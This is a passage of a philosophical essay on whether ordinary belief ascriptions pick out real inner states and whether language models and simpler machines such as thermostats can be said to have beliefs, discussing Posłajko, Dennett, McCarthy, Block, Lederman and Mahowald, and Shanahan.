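Posłajko considered this kind of reply in his book and found no deep difference between how causal words work in psychological explanations and how they work elsewhere. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, answers that they work in more than one way elsewhere too. We say that a glass broke because it was fragile, and that the slope of a curve increases because the equation is exponential. The first explanation cites a disposition, and the second cites no cause. He concludes that people's use of "because" is not evidence that they think of beliefs as deep causes.

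That seems right about the word, but it leaves open which kind of explanation Mary's is. Suppose she had thought for ten years that smoking was harming her, and quit last month only because the price of cigarettes doubled. She has the belief and she has quit, yet Egan's sentence is false. So the "because" must mean that the belief and the quitting are linked in some way, and Donald Davidson argued that the link must be causal. A dispositionalist can say instead that Mary's belief is a pattern of dispositions, including a readiness to give up cigarettes for her health, and that in Egan's story her quitting is an exercise of that readiness. A friend could test this by asking whether Mary would have quit if her doctor had convinced her that smoking was harmless. Something in Mary's brain presumably makes the answer true, just as something in the structure of the glass makes it fragile, but it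 doesn't follow that "believes" names the thing in the brain.

Komorowska-Mach, in *Rethinking Folk Realism About Beliefs*, grants Posłajko more than Kalis does. She agrees that people take the mind to contain real inner causes, but denies that they divide these causes into separate beliefs. Before they can talk, babies seem to grasp what other people want and can see, and she finds no good evidence that they do so by ascribing one belief at a time. Adults understand each other in a similarly holistic way. But to tell someone else what they have noticed, they must put it into sentences. A sentence such as "She believes it was affecting her health" expresses only one part of a much richer impression, and philosophers then treat that part as an object.

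Komorowska-Mach compares beliefs to the wind. "The branches broke because it was windy" is a true explanation that refers to the actual weather, but nobody who gives it thinks an object called windiness hit the branches. She also observes that people never ask exactly how many beliefs someone has about a subject, which would be a natural question if they thought of beliefs as stored items. Mary's friends may know very well what she thinks about smoking and have no idea whether that amounts to three beliefs or thirty.

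Posłajko objected that accounts of this general kind may underestimate how strongly ordinary people are committed to mental causation. Komorowska-Mach accepts this commitment, so the objection does not obviously apply to her. She thinks that philosophers overestimate people's commitments, and that the burden of proof is on anyone who says ordinary speakers posit discrete beliefs. Surveys might not help much, because the questions would probably impose philosophers' categories on respondents.

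Horowitz comes close to answering the previous section's question of whether speakers would stop using the word "believes" if they learned that nothing inside the believer carries the content. He imagines a report that scientists have found the mechanism behind human behaviour and that beliefs are not part of it. He suspects that people who accepted the report would not conclude that nobody believes anything. If he is right, "believes" differs in this respect from "witch". He does not suggest that people would be as willing to give up content, since he thinks it is crucial to the ordinary notion of belief that a belief is a belief that something is so.

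Kalis also cites examples from outside the West. The Russian verb *sčitat'* roughly means "believe", but according to the linguist Anna Gladkova it applies to opinions that someone has taken time to form, and it doesn't suggest that the person is willing to argue for them. The anthropologist Matthew Carey found that people in some communities in the Moroccan High Atlas generally explain what others do by pointing to other behaviour or to appearance, such as a man being unshaven. These cases show that people can get along without citing inner beliefs, but Egan's sentence could still be about inner causes when an English speaker says it, even if a Moroccan villager would explain Mary's decision differently.

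Schwitzgebel suspects that the ordinary concept of belief contains conflicting strands. People sometimes talk as if beliefs were stored deep inside us and produced our dispositions. But if they imagine an alien like Rudolfo, they are inclined to say that he has beliefs, whatever his interior is like. We could make the concept precise in either way, and would have to choose between them on practical grounds. His view seems the most plausible reading of the evidence, which is mainly a few example sentences and imagined cases. If it is right, Posłajko has not shown that Mary's friends are mistaken about her when they explain why she quit.

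Much of his disagreement with the critics is then about words. By his own definition, an anti-realist about belief must hold that ordinary speakers are wrong about what beliefs are. Kalis remarks that if ordinary speakers aren't wrong, his position comes much closer to a modest realism.

### Beliefs that depend on those who ascribe them

Tadeusz Zawidzki and Devin Sanchez Curry think that belief can be a natural kind, and so real by Posłajko's standard, even if nothing inside believers unites it. Zawidzki compares belief to money. Economists make surprising and successful predictions about money, although what counts as money depends on what people believe and prefer. Belief also supports good predictions, for example when a detective plans a trap around what a suspect thinks the police know. In reply to a similar point, Posłajko had argued that our success at predicting people doesn't show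 that we use a theory about beliefs to do it. Zawidzki agrees that we often manage without one, but thinks that long-range plans such as the detective's depend on tracking what others believe.

Boyd holds that a natural kind needs a mechanism to hold it together, and Zawidzki offers two. One is natural selection, which tends to produce creatures that behave as if they had sensible beliefs and desires. These creatures don't need to represent the rules of good reasoning, just as a bird's wing doesn't need to represent the principles of aerodynamics. The other mechanism is social, and Zawidzki bases it on Brandom's scorekeeping. On this account, believing something is a social role, a little like being a mother. Other people hold a speaker to what follows from his words, so we can predict that someone who says Cleveland is north of Columbus will also accept that Columbus is south of Cleveland.

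Zawidzki supports the social account by contrasting belief ascriptions with guesses about ordinary causes. If I think I have COVID and test negative, I have to drop the idea. But if a man says his team will lose and then bets on it to win, his friends needn't conclude that they were wrong about what he believes. They can ask him to explain himself or change his bet. Similarly, if Mary tells everyone that smoking is ruining her health and then lights a cigarette, her friends may hold her to what she said. Zawidzki doesn't deny that belief ascriptions also work as causal hypotheses, but he argues that a theory which keeps only that role revises the ordinary concept as much as his own does.

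In discussing the idea of socially made beliefs in his book, Posłajko accepted that people who ascribe beliefs may have much in common, and that ascribing beliefs to people may change how they behave. But he argued that to show belief is a natural kind, one would have to show that the people to whom beliefs are ascribed share important properties. He compared this with race, where a scientific account of why some people sort others into races would not show that the people in each group have anything significant in common.

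Curry finds a gap in this reply. To show that believers share no such properties, Posłajko cites an earlier chapter about whether belief is a kind of inner cognitive state. Believers could still be alike in some other way, and Curry thinks they are, because each behaves, thinks and feels in a pattern that fits some ascriber's idea of a person who takes the world to be a certain way. He compares beliefs with poisons, which doctors consider real even though they differ chemically and belong together only because of what they do to living things.

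Curry also argues that it matters whether an ascription is true. In his example, Alicja wants to predict how her friends Jan and Lena will bet on a football match. She will do well only if they believe what she thinks they believe about Poland's chances. Accusations of witchcraft also have terrible effects, but their truth can't explain anything, because none of them are true. Since Posłajko agrees that belief ascriptions are often true, Curry thinks he should also admit that the beliefs explain something. Curry says he has no conclusive proof, and his examples leave Posłajko a possible reply. Alicja's success shows that she is right about something in Jan and Lena, but not that they resemble everyone else who holds the same belief. The example of the scholar and the student was meant to cast doubt on that resemblance.

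Bruno Mölder is closer to Posłajko on whether science can explain content in more basic terms, but he too makes ascription part of what belief is. Posłajko had posed a dilemma for such views. If the judgments of actual interpreters settle what Mary believes, it is hard to see how those interpreters could be mistaken about her, but if those judgments don't settle it, interpretation seems to play no part in making her a believer. Mölder answers that a belief's canonical ascription constitutes it, and that ascription presumably need not match what any particular observer thinks. Mary's friends could then be wrong about her, even though what she believes depends on interpretation.

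### Reasoning and the need for inner states

Piotr Kozak defends the view that Posłajko thinks we have no good reason to hold. Suppose Mary reasons that if smoking were harmless, her cough would have gone by now, and since it hasn't gone, smoking is not harmless. With p for "smoking is harmless" and q for "the cough has gone", her reasoning has the form that logicians call modus tollens:

p → q, ¬q, therefore ¬p

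A rule of logic can't make anyone quit smoking by itself. According to Kozak, it can influence Mary only if she accepts the rule and both premises, and this leads her to accept the conclusion. Unless we allow something supernatural, an unbroken causal chain must connect her accepting them to her accepting the conclusion. The links in that chain are beliefs, which are attitudes to propositions. Their content must also stay the same over time and from one person to another, or nobody could tell whether Mary was following the rule. Kozak concludes that beliefs have effects and that we can tell them apart, which he thinks is enough to make them real in Posłajko's sense.

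Kozak calls this the rational indispensability argument, after Quine and Putnam's argument that we should accept that numbers exist because our best scientific theories need them. In his version, the theories explain how norms of rationality affect what people do. He also draws on the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt, who held that a rule for behaviour must rest on facts about what is possible. A law that required people to move faster than light would bind nobody. By the same reasoning, if the rules of logic bind us, our minds must have some way of acting on them.

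Kozak's argument needs only the premise that people sometimes reason by the rules of logic, which is hard to deny. An experiment by Peter Wason might be taken as evidence that logic doesn't guide us at all. People had to choose which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. In Kozak's version, the cards show 3, 8, blue and red, and the rule is that a card with an even number on one side is blue on the other. The correct choice is the 8 and the red card. Fewer than a tenth of Wason's original participants chose correctly, but Kozak replies that some did.

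Horowitz's own theory of the mind raises a more serious difficulty, although he does not direct it at Kozak. He believes that we have inner states with a logical structure, rather like that of sentences, but with no content at all. Modus tollens is valid whatever p and q stand for. If Mary's inner states had the right structure and affected one another in the right way, she could get from the premises to the conclusion even if those states had no content. Kozak's argument would then show that something real and structured goes on inside her, but not that it includes beliefs about smoking.

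Kozak allows that beliefs may be patterns of dispositions, provided that such patterns can have effects. He compares them to a score of 10 on the Apgar scale, which doctors use to assess newborns. The score comes from a measuring practice and isn't part of the baby, but Kozak considers it real. A dispositionalist could therefore accept his whole argument and still deny that Mary has a discrete inner state for each belief.

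Witold Hensel doubts that asking about natural kinds can settle any of this. Suppose "belief" works as Putnam and Kripke thought "water" works, picking out a kind whose nature scientists will discover. Whenever evidence counts against some claim about beliefs, a realist can then say that we were wrong about what beliefs are like, not about whether they exist. For instance, philosophers used to assume that a person's beliefs must be roughly consistent to explain what she does. Some realists now say that one part of a person's mind may store the belief that Marty loves cheesecake while another stores the belief that he hates it. Hensel objects that if realists can give up so much of what we thought about beliefs, their realism has little content.

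Hensel thinks the more liberal tests let in too much. A category passes if it supports successful predictions, and many categories we no longer take seriously did that. For well over a thousand years, physicians made useful predictions by classing some people as choleric. Hensel suggests that this category may still support more predictions than argon, a gas that reacts with almost nothing. Passing such a test therefore doesn't show that beliefs are real. Hensel would go back to asking whether generalisations about belief are roughly true, for example that people who want to stay healthy tend to avoid what they think is harming them.

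### From Mary to machines

If Kalis is right, Egan's sentence doesn't mean that any particular thing happened inside Mary, and the word "believes" gives no reason to demand an inner cause in a machine. Komorowska-Mach extends her own account to machines. She thinks that when people say a moth flies at a light bulb because it believes the bulb is the moon, or that a language model believes something, they are tracking a stable organisation that guides what the system does, without positing separate beliefs inside it. The organisation still has to exist, so someone who learned that a person had been typing the chatbot's answers would have good reason to withdraw the claim that the chatbot believed something.

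Posłajko's view doesn't support the demand either, although he thinks that ordinary speakers do expect beliefs to be stored inner causes. On his account, people probably don't meet that expectation, but it is still true to say that they have beliefs. It would be unfair to hold machines to a standard that Mary fails. We should ask instead whether a machine shows enough of the pattern that makes it true to say that she believes something. Schwitzgebel thinks that Posłajko, who calls the concept of belief "plastic", ought to welcome extending it to artificial systems. Schwitzgebel himself would for now prefer a separate word, belief*, which doesn't commit us to saying that a system has conscious experience.

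On the social accounts, whether a machine counts as a believer depends largely on how it fits into our dealings with one another. Zawidzki mentions that we already predict a chess program by assuming it will make the most rational moves, and that this works because of what its programmers did. A machine could therefore fit the pattern of a believer without having evolved. Whether a machine could occupy the social role is less clear. Mary's friends can hold her to what she said about smoking, but if Leighton is right that a model cannot own its commitments, users can't hold a model to anything in the same way. Curry's account asks for a pattern of acting, thinking and feeling that fits what we expect of a believer, so a machine that felt nothing might fit only part of it.

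Kozak's argument gives us a reason to look for states with stable contents and real effects, in people and machines alike. If a model changes its answer because it has followed modus tollens, by Kozak's reasoning it has real beliefs. If researchers could show that it has no such states, Kozak would have to say that logic does not guide the model, however logical its answers look. Horowitz would expect them to find structure at most, and would deny that the structure was about anything. Hensel's complaint also applies to researchers who look for beliefs inside a machine. They need to say beforehand which generalisations about believers a state must obey to count as a belief, or they could call almost anything they found a belief.

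## A thermostat, a model's invented name, and beliefs posited because they explain

Some very simple machines may also meet a standard that Mary can meet. McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", welcomed this. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he argued that even a thermostat can have beliefs. He held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand how the machine is built, predict what it will do, or repair it.

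An ascription of belief can do well on one of the two tests, legitimacy and usefulness, and badly on the other. McCarthy ascribes beliefs to a thermostat partly to provoke people who consider such talk sloppy, and he admits that nobody needs to do this to study a thermostat. An engineer may find it useful to say that a model "thinks it's still January", but the remark is legitimate only if it conveys the same information about the model as it would about a colleague.

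The thermostat in McCarthy's example turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold, turns it off when the room is a degree too warm, and otherwise leaves it alone. He writes B(s, p) for "the machine, when in state s, believes the sentence p". He assigns the thermostat just three beliefs, that the room is too cold, that it is too hot and that it is OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He doesn't assign it even a belief about whether the heat is on. The thermostat doesn't have to understand the concept "too cold", because the sentence p is in our language, not the thermostat's.

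Without rules for doing it well, we could assign beliefs to anything. McCarthy wants the beliefs to be mostly consistent, to change sensibly with what the machine observes, and to explain its behaviour as an attempt to reach its goals. If two assignments explain the behaviour equally well, he prefers the one with fewer beliefs, so a stone gets none. Assignments can also turn out to be wrong. When it was too hot upstairs in his house, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat was mistaken about the water. It turned out that a valve was stuck and neither thermostat was mistaken.

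The test of legitimacy compares machines with people, so the dispute about what we say of Mary also applies to it. The thermostat may fit the realist's formula from the first section better than Mary does. It has a separate physical state for each of its beliefs, and these states cause the signals to the furnace. A representationalist who denies that it believes anything must argue that these states lack content or don't play a rich enough role. McCarthy doesn't rely on separate states. He allows us to describe a machine's beliefs in whatever language suits us, whether or not the machine represents any sentences.

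### Stances and patterns

Daniel Dennett described three stances we can take to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, we use what its parts are for and assume that they work. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly.

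Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, compares two ways of predicting the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off. Someone who takes the physical stance applies this rule to each cell and can predict the grid perfectly. But some groups of cells, called gliders, travel diagonally across the grid, and others, called eaters, destroy them. Someone who thinks in terms of gliders and eaters can predict quickly and is usually right, unless stray debris gets in the way.

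A computer built from such parts could play chess against itself. It would need about ten trillion cells, and with cells a millimetre wide the screen would be three kilometres across. To predict its next move from the physical stance, we would have to calculate the states of trillions of cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. From the intentional stance, we just work out White's best move. That prediction may be wrong, because the program may play badly, but it takes vastly less calculation. Dennett thinks the intentional stance spares us as much calculation with people. We know that someone will duck if we throw a brick at him, and nobody could work that out by tracing the effects of light from the brick through his nervous system.

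What makes such a pattern real? Dennett's answer uses a picture of 900 dots, each black or white, that shows five black bars with some stray dots. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. It is usually shorter to describe the bars and then give the exceptions. By a standard formula from information theory, if a fraction q of the dots depart from the bars at random, the exceptions take at best about

900 × H(q) bits, where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

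Listing the wrong dots takes about 73 bits if one dot in a hundred is wrong, about 730 if a quarter are, and 900 if half are. In the last case, knowing about the bars saves nothing. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone finds it. Beliefs would then be real because descriptions that mention them compress and predict what people do.

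Philosophers disagree about whether this is realism. Fodor would accept beliefs as real only if the same pattern also appeared, more clearly, among structures in the brain. Dennett doesn't require this, because many small causes can together produce an approximate order that none of them contains. He calls his position mild realism and compares beliefs to centres of gravity. One critic objected that centres of gravity are useful fictions, and another that they are real. Dennett replies that they are good abstract objects because they are useful, whereas the centre of the smallest sphere enclosing every sock he has ever lost is just as well defined but useless.

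Dennett's account looks less realist when two people find different patterns in the same data. Suppose Jones uses a simple pattern with many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one with fewer. If both win money by betting on what comes next, Dennett thinks there may be no ground for calling only one of them right. Two users might likewise ascribe different beliefs to a chatbot and both predict it fairly well. An instrumentalist, who values ascriptions only as tools for prediction, would be happy with that result. *Really Real Patterns (2022)* finds it unclear how far Dennett's account is committed to realism, and proposes a stricter test in which a short program must be able to interpret the physical system as having the pattern. Even without this test, Dennett requires more than an instrumentalist does, because the shorter description has to exist. But he does not require a discrete state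 for each belief, so ascribing a belief on his account commits us to little.

### Marion Starlight

Many people think we can explain what language models do without crediting them with beliefs. The psychologist Alison Gopnik calls them a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, that passes on what people have written. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) develop this idea into a view they call bibliotechnism, on which models have no beliefs, desires or intentions. A photocopy of a biography can refer to Shakespeare, even though the copier has no intentions, because the words come from an author who was writing about him. Lederman and Mahowald call such meaning derivative, and contrast it with basic meaning, which only an agent with beliefs, desires and intentions can give to words.

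The bibliotechnist can also account for the new sentences that models write. A program that replaces the names in existing sentences with other names might print "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, since the program copies the structure of the sentence as well as the words. Modern models similarly depend on their training text being intelligible, and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that a new sentence can take its meaning from old ones.

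New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person, and give true facts without revealing who it was. The model wrote that "Marion Starlight" was born in the eighteenth century, played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but no author had used it for him, so the model had no earlier use to copy. In another example, a model draws a picture out of typed characters, then names and describes its parts, so both the names and the things they name are new.

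Human intentions might give the name its meaning in some other way, but each proposal faces an objection. The intentions could come from the people who rate a model's answers during training, but Lederman and Mahowald expect that models without this training could do the task well enough. The developers might intend the model's words to have meaning, much as the maker of a thermometer intends its readings to refer to temperatures nobody has thought of. But one team could build a network as a chatbot and another could build the same network to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be strange if only the chatbot's invented names meant anything. The user who wrote the request might supply the intention, but the name would seem to refer just as well if a random process had produced the request.

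That leaves the reader, whom Lederman and Mahowald consider the bibliotechnist's best hope. But if a reader's understanding were enough, marks the wind blew into the sand would really be about Shakespeare if they happened to spell a sentence with his name. A more careful theory says that words mean whatever lets readers gain the most knowledge from them. Lederman and Mahowald object with an imagined frog that has evolved to croak something like "rain" only on nights before it rains. We could learn about the weather from the frog, but it would not be speaking English.

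According to a standard theory that goes back to Saul Kripke, someone who introduces a name must intend to use it to refer to something. If GPT-4 intended to refer to Robespierre, its new name is no more puzzling than one a novelist makes up. Interpretationists can say that it did, because they hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald judge such a hypothesis by how accurate its predictions are, how wide a range of circumstances it covers, and how easily we can derive predictions from it. The hypothesis that an apple desires to reach the ground does badly by these standards, because we can't say when the apple has the desire except by watching it fall. We can explain a friend's behaviour well by saying that she desires coffee, since we can predict that she will want no more after several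 cups and will probably want some tomorrow.

People can be wrong about which explanations are good. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and giving stock replies. Someone it fooled for an hour might explain its replies by its beliefs, but an explanation based on the stock replies would also predict its blunders. Lederman and Mahowald think modern models are different. If we tell one that Lu is a professor of French history, it may say that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. We could in principle derive all this from its weights, but it is far easier to say that the model believes what we told it and has general beliefs about professors. Such explanations may work even when the model says something false. If it makes up that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will place Lu's office in Cambridge. If it contradicted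 itself whenever we asked about Lu, we would have to stop saying that it had beliefs about Lu.

None of this requires consciousness or a particular inner state for each belief. Lederman and Mahowald claim only that new names give us some evidence that models have attitudes. In an earlier version of their paper, they also argued that bibliotechnism would explain the names in a more complex and less predictive way. In the published version, they allow that a bibliotechnist could simply deny that the new names mean anything, and they have some sympathy for this response.

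The evidence therefore depends heavily on our sense that "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre. Much of the description also fits Louis Antoine de Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee and was guillotined on the same day. An interpretationist would have to ask the model more questions to find out whom it meant. An answer that Starlight was born in Arras, as Robespierre was, would support the original ascription. If some answers fitted Robespierre and others Saint-Just, we would have reason to doubt that the model had ever settled on either.

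### Accepting what our explanations need

Someone who rejects interpretationism can still argue from explanation to existence:

1. We should accept whatever our best explanations need.
2. Our best explanations of what some AI systems do need beliefs and desires.
3. So we should accept that these systems have beliefs and desires.

This is an indispensability argument, like Kozak's argument about Mary's reasoning. List (2025) uses one in *Can AI systems have free will?* to defend the possibility of AI agency. He borrows the intentional stance from Dennett but treats its success as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one. Similarly, we have evidence for gravity because it explains so much, but gravity does not consist in our explanations.

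List says that a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternative possibilities to choose from, and controls its actions. He argues that a correct description of a system as a mechanism doesn't make it wrong to describe the system as an agent, and he points out that people are biological mechanisms too. This is his answer to the objection that an AI system is just a mechanism and that talk of its goals is at most a handy shortcut. He also denies that a deterministic program rules out choice. The same beliefs and goals can correspond to many detailed states of a computer, and those states may lead to different actions. So the beliefs and goals can leave several actions open even when the exact state of the machine leaves only one.

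His condition about control requires more than interpretationism does. A mental state controls an action only if the agent would not have acted that way without the state, and would still have acted that way with it in similar circumstances. Suppose GPT-4 wrote as it did because it intended to describe Robespierre. Then it should have written something else if it had intended to describe Danton, and it should still describe Robespierre if we reword the request slightly. The intention need not be a discrete item in the network, but the answer must depend on some state of the system. Someone who learned that there was no such state would have to withdraw the explanation.

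The strength of this argument depends on why we need beliefs in our explanations. McCarthy listed several reasons for ascribing beliefs to a program even when we have its complete code. For example, we can rarely observe the program's exact state, and a simulation might be a billion times too slow. All his reasons concern limits on what we can know and calculate, whereas physicists don't posit gravity to save computing time. A being without those limits might predict the program without mentioning beliefs, and our having them seems poor evidence that beliefs exist.

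List sometimes argues from our limits too, saying that a system may count as an agent if it is too complex for us to explain in any other way. In his better argument, a committee member raises her arm because she intends to vote yes. The exact state of her brain is too specific to be the explanation, since she would have raised her arm even if a few neurons had fired differently. A being who could follow every neuron would still miss something if it didn't notice that her arm went up whenever she had that intention. If some state of a language model makes a difference in this way, we have a reason to accept that state that does not depend on how fast we can calculate. Whether any state does so is largely an empirical question.

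### Too many believers

Critics think this reasoning attributes beliefs to far too many things. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints a passage in which John Searle calls McCarthy's claim about the thermostat his favourite exaggerated claim about computers. Searle once asked McCarthy what his thermostat believed, and McCarthy named the same three beliefs. Searle responded with the Chinese room argument, described in the second section.

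List avoids the conclusion that thermostats have beliefs by requiring that treating a system as an agent explain it clearly better than any alternative. A thermostat or an ordinary chess computer doesn't qualify, because a simpler mechanical description works just as well. McCarthy accepts the conclusion, and Lederman and Mahowald play down its importance. They point out that on many views spiders and fish have beliefs too, and nobody fears that fish will become superintelligent. Both replies seem reasonable. The indispensability argument doesn't support the thermostat's beliefs, since nobody needs them to explain anything, so McCarthy can argue only that ascribing them is legitimate. And if he is right, we learn very little from hearing that something has beliefs. We can't conclude, for example, that a thermostat will remember yesterday's temperature or be surprised by a cold night.

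In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita makes a related objection, that interpretationism (which he calls interpretivism) leads us to ascribe psychological states to machines that have nothing like them. We might explain a robot vacuum cleaner by saying that it wants to survey the flat for dust, but he thinks this explanation doesn't match reality. Words such as "believe" and "know" imply the psychology of living things, and philosophers disagree about what they mean. DeVita also argues that our habit of inferring mental states evolved for dealing with other humans and misleads us when we talk to a chatbot.

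Interpretationists can agree about the vacuum cleaner if a description of its sensors and cleaning routine predicts its behavior better, and they can agree that mind-reading sometimes goes wrong, as it did with ELIZA. But they deny that "believes" means a state of a living brain, and the dispute about Mary gave little reason to think that it does. If listeners get the wrong idea, speakers should be more careful, but the ascription may still be true.

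DeVita's own proposal is to describe models without psychological words. In what he calls a K-state, a system takes a query such as "What colour is the sky?", searches its stored information and returns a single correct answer. A B-state adds a degree of certainty, and a D-state ranks the possible answers by some goal. The three states are meant to correspond roughly to knowledge, belief and desire. David Chalmers's "quasi-beliefs" serve a similar purpose, but DeVita finds them hollow. A search engine that returns "blue" would seem to be in a K-state, so systems qualify for these states about as easily as a thermostat qualifies for beliefs. DeVita leaves it to experimenters to connect his states with processes in real networks. Until they do, we can use his scheme to predict that the model will give some answer about Lu's office, but not that the answer will be Cambridge.

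Lederman and Mahowald compare beliefs mainly with the full story about training and weights, which is hopeless to use. A simpler mechanical explanation of "Marion Starlight" may be a more serious rival. Perhaps the network retrieves facts that usually go with "Robespierre" and swaps in a new name, as their own name-swapping program does. This explanation belongs to the design stance, needs no intention, and predicts that the facts will be true of Robespierre. It accounts less well for the picture made of typed characters, because there are no stored facts about a new picture. We could add another mechanism for that case, but if every new test needed another one, it would become easier to say that the model knew what its names stood for.

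Lederman and Mahowald doubt that better tools for studying networks will weaken the case for beliefs, since the results tend to be as hard to use as those of neuroscience. That seems too confident, because researchers might discover a simple mechanism that predicts a model's answers, including its mistakes, better than any beliefs do. By their own criteria, this would count against attributing beliefs to the model. An interpretationist doesn't require any particular inner state for belief, but what we find inside a network can still change which explanation is best.

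### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block argues that whether a machine is intelligent can depend on how it works inside, even if its behaviour is faultless. He imagines programmers who list every possible typed conversation, up to an hour long, in which one side always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line. After each further sentence, it does the same with everything typed so far. The machine can respond sensibly to any remark, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers.

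Block compares it to a man named Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius, but is copying each grandmaster's moves against the other. Once we know the method, his play is no evidence of intelligence. Block claims only that at least one way of producing sensible replies does not count as intelligent. He allows that a thinker could work differently from us, and if we met Martians who talked and traded with us but processed information very differently, he would count them as intelligent.

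He was arguing against a theory of intelligence, but his example is also a problem for interpretationists. If the machine always answers as Aunt Bertha would, we can predict its answers by assuming that it believes what she believes, which is much easier than searching the list. Lederman and Mahowald could dismiss ELIZA because its stock replies explain its blunders, but Block's machine makes no blunders. An interpretationist could accept that it has beliefs, or could say that its programmers' beliefs explain its replies better. The second answer is more convincing, since somebody had to think of each reply and record it. List's condition about control supports the same conclusion. To stop the machine "believing" that Bertha's nephew was unreliable, we would have to rewrite a vast number of separate entries, because there is no single state to change.

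No actual language model could work like Block's look-up machine. If the user had only a thousand possible remarks at each of thirty turns, the programmers would have to prepare for 1000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, conversations, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A bibliotechnist might still say that a model, like Jones, echoes other people, namely those who wrote its training text. But if Block's machine had called Robespierre "Marion Starlight", one of its programmers would have thought of the name first, whereas nobody had thought of it for GPT-4. Block's reason for denying intelligence to his machine therefore doesn't apply to the model, at least when it makes up a name, though it doesn't follow that the model thinks. Block suspects that thinking requires a certain richness of processing, and he admits that he can't say what this richness is. If the same is true of belief,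 saying that a model believes something commits us to a claim about its internal processing, but so far only that it doesn't work like the look-up machine's.

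## A chatbot's factual answer, taken literally, loosely or as pretence

Alice asks Bob which country lies south of Rwanda, and he says he thinks it's Burundi. Bob is often wrong about such things, so she asks a chatbot called BOT, which also says Burundi. Alice might then say that both Bob and BOT knew. Shanahan (2022) uses this example in *Talking About Large Language Models* to ask whether "know" has the same sense in both cases. Unlike the name "Marion Starlight", BOT's answer could have come directly from its training text, so it is easier to doubt that BOT knows anything.

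Bob understands that Alice wants to know something and that his reply will affect what she believes. If she doubts him, he can look at a map or ask someone. BOT is a language model inside a larger program, which inserts Alice's question into a script that she never sees. The script introduces a conversation between a user and a knowledgeable AI, gives a few sample questions and answers, and stops where the reply to Alice should come. The model then predicts how the script is likely to continue.

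Shanahan considers the bare model separately from the whole program. He thinks it would be a category mistake to say that the bare model knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda, since at most it knows that the word "Burundi" is likely to follow certain other words. He argues that this is different from knowing a fact because a model can also predict "little" after "Twinkle, twinkle", and nobody can know that twinkle twinkle little. He accepts that a model can be said to contain knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does.

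The nursery rhyme shows that predicting a word isn't enough for knowing a fact, but it doesn't rule out that a system that predicts words also knows some facts. A student who completes the sentence "The country south of Rwanda is" may well do so because she knows the answer.

Shanahan sees no category mistake in asking whether the whole program has beliefs, but he thinks a simple program like BOT has none, because nothing has beliefs about our world unless it can revise them in the light of evidence from that world. He accepts Alice's remark as casual shorthand, like saying that a phone thinks we're in the car park. The shorthand is harmless for phones because nobody takes it seriously enough to ask their phone to try harder. But people do encourage language models in this way, and telling a model to "think step by step" can improve its reasoning. Shanahan concludes that researchers can no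 longer safely rely on the shorthand, especially with policy makers or the media.

Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, denies that he meant, as some readers thought, that language models cannot have beliefs because they are just word predictors. He asks when it is appropriate to use the word "belief", and he thinks it fits best when someone finds something out and then acts differently. A person asked whether a pot across the room is full of water can go and look. A simple chatbot can't, but a system that takes in images, fetches web pages or controls a robot comes closer, so we can speak of its beliefs with fewer caveats. Many current assistants can search the web, so by this standard we have more reason to say that they know where Burundi is than to say that BOT does.

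However, few people who know where Burundi is have gone there to check. They learned it from a teacher or an atlas, and they still know it without a map to hand. Shanahan can reply that he requires a general ability to learn from the world, which these people have, rather than a check on each fact. But then the case against BOT would apply equally to anything else it said, however well it answered.

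### Predicting words and tracking truth

In 2022 Shanahan wrote that a bare model doesn't "really" know anything because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. He now regrets such sentences, which invite the charge of the redescription fallacy (see the first section). Millière and Buckner point out that a model trained only to predict text may also have learned to translate. They add that people who commit the fallacy ignore post-training, which adapts the model to other aims, such as giving helpful and honest answers.

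In his first paper, Shanahan argued that post-training leaves us with a model of how words are distributed, slightly skewed towards words that human raters approve of. That may be true, but it doesn't tell us how the network arrives at those words. If raters prefer correct answers, a network that somehow kept track of which statements are true might do better than one that didn't. Shanahan claimed that the mechanisms inside a bare model, whatever they are, cannot be sensitive to truth. Researchers can't establish this from the training objective alone and have to examine the trained network.

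Exposing the fallacy doesn't show that BOT knows the answer, either. Millière and Buckner accept that models memorise some of their training text and can be right for the wrong reasons. BOT may simply have stored a sentence about Burundi.

### The answer as a prop

According to several widely held theories of meaning, BOT hasn't told Alice anything. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, points out that chatbots seem to lack the communicative intentions and causal links that some of these theories require. Others require speakers to follow conventions that they could have broken, and chatbots don't seem to do that either. On these theories, chatbots' output should be meaningless, yet people plainly learn things from it.

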